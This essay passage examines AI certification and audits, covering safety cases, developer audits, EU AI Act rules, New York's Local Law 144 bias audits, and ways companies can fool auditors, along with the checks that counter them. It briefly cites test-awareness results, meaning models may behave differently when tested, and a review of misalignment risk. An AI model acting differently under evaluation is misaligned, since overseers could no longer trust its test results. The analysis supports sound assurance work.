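The disadvantage is that a neat structure can make weak evidence look strong. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and report recurring weaknesses, including comparisons without an explicit threshold and test results without stated quality criteria. Somebody must also decide what risk is acceptable, and the company that writes the case usually wants to sell the product. A certifier could review the case independently, but its statement would mean that it found the argument convincing, which is a weaker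 claim than that the system passed a fixed test.

### Auditing the developer

The bank can examine its own instructions and software, but it knows little about how the developer trained the language model. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would show that the developer has procedures for managing AI risks, perhaps including how it announces updates. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes more demanding audits for the developers of the most capable models. Outside auditors would get secure access to confidential information, check the company's safety claims and evaluate its practices. They would examine the whole company, partly because a model can do harm inside it before there is a product to certify.

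Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice. They recommend level 2, which gives auditors deeper access and relies less on the company's word, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

Outside reviewers can have very limited access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), reviewers from the evaluation organisation METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. A review of a company's report can find gaps in its reasoning but can't establish that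 the underlying facts are right.

An audit of the developer could support one part of the bank's safety case, such as the claim that the developer tests updates before releasing them. Even a thorough audit would not show whether the bank's adviser gives good advice about loans.

### The code of practice and the Commission's new role

The AI Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to meet them. It has chapters on transparency and copyright, and one on safety and security for the models with the greatest potential for widespread harm. Developers can rely on a code that the EU authorities have assessed as adequate. But the European Parliament and Council say such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. In July 2026 they removed the Commission's power to approve the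 code through a binding act. Signing the code commits a developer to certain conduct but doesn't certify its model, and the bank can't use the signature to show that the adviser meets the requirements for high-risk systems.

The same amendment gives the Commission a role in assessing some AI systems before release. Its AI Office now exclusively supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model that the provider, or another company in the same group, developed. It also supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. Under the new Article 75(1e), if such a system is high-risk and needs a third-party assessment, the AI Office is responsible for that assessment. The Commission delegates the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf and which the provider pays directly.

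This covers only a narrow set of systems. Of the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can need assessment by a notified body, and the rule for systems built on a company's own model excludes AI in products regulated under Annex I. A likely case is a developer that sells an emotion-recognition tool based on its own model. The general-purpose model itself needs no certificate. The rule would not cover the loan adviser, because the bank rents its model from another company and providers assess credit systems themselves.

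Where the rule does apply, the Commission chooses the assessor, so a provider can't look for a lenient one. But the AI Office would later have to supervise a system whose release it had approved, and might be reluctant to admit that the approval was a mistake.

### Would a certificate mislead?

Most people who want to extend assurance to general-purpose systems don't want a traditional certificate. Lee and colleagues think safety cases can stay credible as systems change, but describe the result as "continuous learning rather than static certification". Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change. They argue that this is better than making the public trust companies to check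 their own work.

The case against certificates is that customers won't read the conditions. Someone who sees a certification mark on the loan adviser will probably assume that it covers today's version and any question they ask. The test-awareness results strengthen this objection, because a certificate could be wrong on the day it was issued, even if the certifier drew its sample carefully.

The objection seems decisive for now against certifying a general-purpose model as a whole. There is no domain to sample from, and nobody can yet say how well a model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in use. A certificate for the bank's adviser is easier to defend if it covers a narrow set of checkable claims, names the exact version and ends when the supplier changes the model. Such a certificate could be expensive to maintain. If the supplier replaced its model every six months and testing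 took two months, the adviser would be uncertified for a third of the time, unless the supplier kept the old version running while the certifier tested the new one.

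## How well have audits and certificates worked in practice?

TÜV AUSTRIA audits AI systems for clients who choose to be audited. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that rely on software to screen job applicants to commission a yearly audit. TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors have described the faults they find, and New York's law shows how companies behave when audit results could embarrass them.

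### Faults that auditors report

Schweighofer and colleagues list typical mistakes from TÜV AUSTRIA's certification audits. Some teams define the application domain more broadly than their data cover, for example by training and testing only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland when customers will use the system all over Europe. Others simulate difficult operating conditions by applying filters to ordinary images, so neither the training data nor the test data include the real conditions.

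Many faults are in the testing itself. Test sets are too small, and some teams skip the statistical test or base it on wrong assumptions. Some examine only the cases that went well. Even when unusual cases point to a systematic weakness, a team may ignore it because the overall score looks good enough.

More problems appear after release. Teams fail to notice that the data have shifted, or keep no log of when the fallback procedure took over, which makes errors hard to trace. Occasionally the problem is the earlier decision to use machine learning, when a few rules written by an expert could have done the job.

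The list has no counts, so it is unclear whether undersized test sets turned up in most audits or only a few. It also comes from TÜV AUSTRIA, a certifier with a commercial interest in showing that audits are needed. But the faults are specific, and even a very good test of the finished model would not reveal some of them, such as the missing fallback logs.

### What New York's bias audit calculates

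City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers to use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor works out the share of candidates the tool selects from each sex, each ethnic group and each combination of the two, and then calculates

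impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

This is the calculation behind the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no minimum. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) confirms that the law doesn't require employers to act on a bad result. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

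The city's rules include a worked example with 14 combinations of sex and ethnic origin. The table shows four of them, with a last column added to show how much depends on one person:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Impact ratio | Ratio with one more person selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 1.00 | (comparison group) |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women | 32 | 15 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
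| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Only the last group falls below 0.8, and with 17 applicants that could easily be chance. The ratio for Black men is above 0.8, but chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1.4% of the time. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the auditor compares 13 groups with white men. Still, someone who looked only for ratios below 0.8 would flag the last group and miss Black men, for whom the evidence of a gap is stronger. DCWP does not require statistical significance.

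Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which would remove three of the 14 groups here. A percentage cutoff is a strange way to deal with small samples. With 100,000 applicants, an auditor could omit a group of 1,900, which is enough people to measure a selection rate to within about two percentage points.

When a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, half of each group scores above the median, and the employer interviews the top 200, of whom 150 are men. The impact ratio is 1.00, which indicates parity, yet men are three times as likely to get an interview.

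The required calculations don't cover age or disability, and they don't show whether the tool picks people who are good at the job. They also exclude anyone whose sex or ethnic origin is unknown, because DCWP forbids auditors to infer it. In the city's example, that excludes 250 people, about 9% of those the tool assessed. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) identified problems with the impact ratios, the groups covered and the reliability of the data. Both authors work for Eticas.ai, an auditing company that built software to automate compliance with the law.

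### Few audits in public

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues sent 155 Cornell University students to look for the published audits as a job applicant would. The students searched for up to 30 minutes per employer in October and November 2023. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

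The other employers may not have broken the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Outsiders can't check this, so they can't tell from a missing audit whether an employer obeyed the law. The researchers call this "null compliance".

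The audits that did appear were favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Even a tool with no bias should produce some low ratios when groups are small. If it selects 45% of everybody, a group of 50 will be selected at less than 0.8 times that rate about 8% of the time. Large samples or employers withholding bad results could explain the shortage of low ratios.

Some evidence suggests that companies withhold audit results. In a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several audit firms had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in New York.

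An employer has a financial reason to behave this way. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.7 would help the person suing. As worded, the law requires only a summary of the most recent audit, so an employer that disliked one result could commission a second audit and publish that instead.

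### Checking the enforcer

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% never reached DCWP. DCWP had found one problem when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies.

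Timko and Schmidt say in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Several may involve the same company. The 32 companies reviewed came from lists of employers known to have published an audit, so the review could not have caught an employer that published nothing.

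DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it relies mainly on complaints, and it received only two about these tools in the period the Comptroller examined, July 2023 to June 2025, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026), an AI-assisted local news report. The low number is weak evidence of compliance, because most of the test calls were misrouted and a rejected applicant may not know that software was involved.

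In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's then head told the city council that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to carry out the law. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller found that it could act on its own initiative, though it rarely did.

DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and review audits more carefully. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, according to Timko and Schmidt. Their firm sells bias audits, so it benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

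The department has changed since then. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients in November, describes a bigger budget, more staff, a new research division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. It advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. A bill introduced in May would create an AI oversight office within DCWP, and City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. More staff will help DCWP check existing audits, but employers will still be free to decide that their tools are out of scope unless the rules change.

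### When the audited company pays

Local Law 144 bars auditors who helped develop or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But employers choose and pay their auditors, and DCWP keeps no list of approved ones. An auditor with a reputation for harsh findings may lose business even if the findings are correct.

There is better evidence on how well audits work from environmental auditing than from AI. Wright and colleagues cite studies that found companies and third-party auditors reporting false pollution data. One, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), was an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally each plant hired its own auditor. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. Those auditors reported more truthfully,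 and the plants then cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to the central fund alone. A certification scheme could make all three changes by having clients pay into a fund, assigning certifiers at random and repeating some of their tests.

A certifier can also miss a fraud without being dishonest. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved material. The notified body TÜV Rheinland, a different company from TÜV AUSTRIA, had approved PIP's quality system and visited repeatedly. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by a German patient, Schmitt, that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise inspections, examine the devices or go through the manufacturer's business records. However,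 it had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not comply. The court left it to national law whether patients could claim damages from the notified body.

The ruling interpreted an older directive, and the EU has since required surprise audits of many medical device manufacturers at least once every five years. The ruling doesn't decide a notified body's duties under the AI Act, but it shows how little a customer can assume from a certificate. If the software firm showed a certifier excellent records and then supplied the bank with a different loan model, a certifier that looked only at records might never find out, and an applicant harmed by the model might have no claim against the certifier.

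### Passing an audit with an unfair model

A provider that wants to deceive an auditor can manipulate the sample. New York's rules do little to prevent this. DCWP lets employers limit the records to a certain period or region if the audit explains why, and it sets no standards for the test data that auditors may use when there are too few records. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules also leave the auditor to work out how to access the tool and what evidence to collect.

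Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for loans, and the model approves 800 of the men and 700 of the women. The impact ratio, which is the women's approval rate divided by the men's, is 0.875. If the bank removes 125 of the 300 refused women from the data it gives the auditor, the women's approval rate appears to be 700 out of 875, or 80%, and the ratio rises to 1.00. An auditor might notice if the missing women were all young or all poor. But Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara showed in 2020 that a company can choose a sample that looks fair and is close enough to the full data that the selection is hard to detect.

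The auditor can guard against this by drawing the sample itself, but only if the list it draws from is complete. To check the list, it could compare it with independent records, such as the number of credit checks the bank bought, or submit applications of its own. If five invented women apply and are refused, and the bank deletes refused women's records at the same rate as before, there is a 93% chance that at least one will be missing from the file. This assumes the bank can't recognise the invented applicants, and it is difficult to invent a convincing credit history without help from a credit bureau.

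Another trick is to show auditors one model and use another for customers. If a bank did this, an auditor who could only send in applications and read the answers would be testing the wrong model. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars, whose software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

Swapping in a different model is harder to hide when the auditor has access to the model's weights. The auditor can record a digital fingerprint of the weights, then run that model on past applications and compare its decisions with the ones customers received. If the live model decides 5% of applications differently, checking 60 randomly chosen cases gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch. The auditor should take the customers' decisions from their letters, because a bank that swaps models could also rewrite its own log.

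Cryptography can also show that a decision came from the audited model, without revealing the model's weights. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the audited model. With each decision, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a short piece of data showing that the model with that fingerprint produced this answer from this input. Anyone can check the proof. Producing it takes far more computation than running the model, which is a minor problem for a simple loan model but a serious one for a large language model.

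The proof covers only the calculation. It would still be valid if the bank had altered an applicant's income before entering it into the model, or if a loan officer overruled approvals for one group afterwards. It also doesn't show that the audited model was fair. For the loan model, I would start with samples drawn by the auditor and comparisons with customers' letters, which are cheaper and also detect changes made outside the model.

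### Do audits make systems better?

Supporters of certification can accept most of this criticism. They argue that an audit makes a company write down what its system is for, test it properly and examine the results before customers use it. TÜV AUSTRIA's list supports this argument, since a team that learns its test data are unrepresentative can fix the problem before release. Wright and colleagues, though critical, also think Local Law 144 is most likely to do good by forcing employers to pause, measure outcomes and discuss whether they need these tools. One employer told them it had complied by no longer using such tools for jobs in New York.

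It is unknown whether that made its hiring fairer. The people who replaced the software may be more or less biased than it was, and the law doesn't require anyone to measure their bias.

None of these sources compares certified systems with similar uncertified ones. TÜV AUSTRIA's list covers only systems it audited, the Comptroller examined enforcement, and Wright and colleagues say the law's design makes it impossible to tell whether discrimination has fallen. A simple comparison would mislead anyway, because careful companies are probably more willing to seek a certificate, and their systems might be better even if the audits achieved nothing. The Gujarat experiment avoids this problem by choosing plants at random, but it compared two ways of auditing and concerned smoke and waste water.

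On this record, audits are more convincing as a way to find faults than as a signal to outsiders. A bank that hires an auditor to find faults in its loan model has good reason to hand over honest data. But if the bank must pass the audit before it can sell or use the model, it has a reason to pick records that favor the model, so the auditor needs the power to check them.
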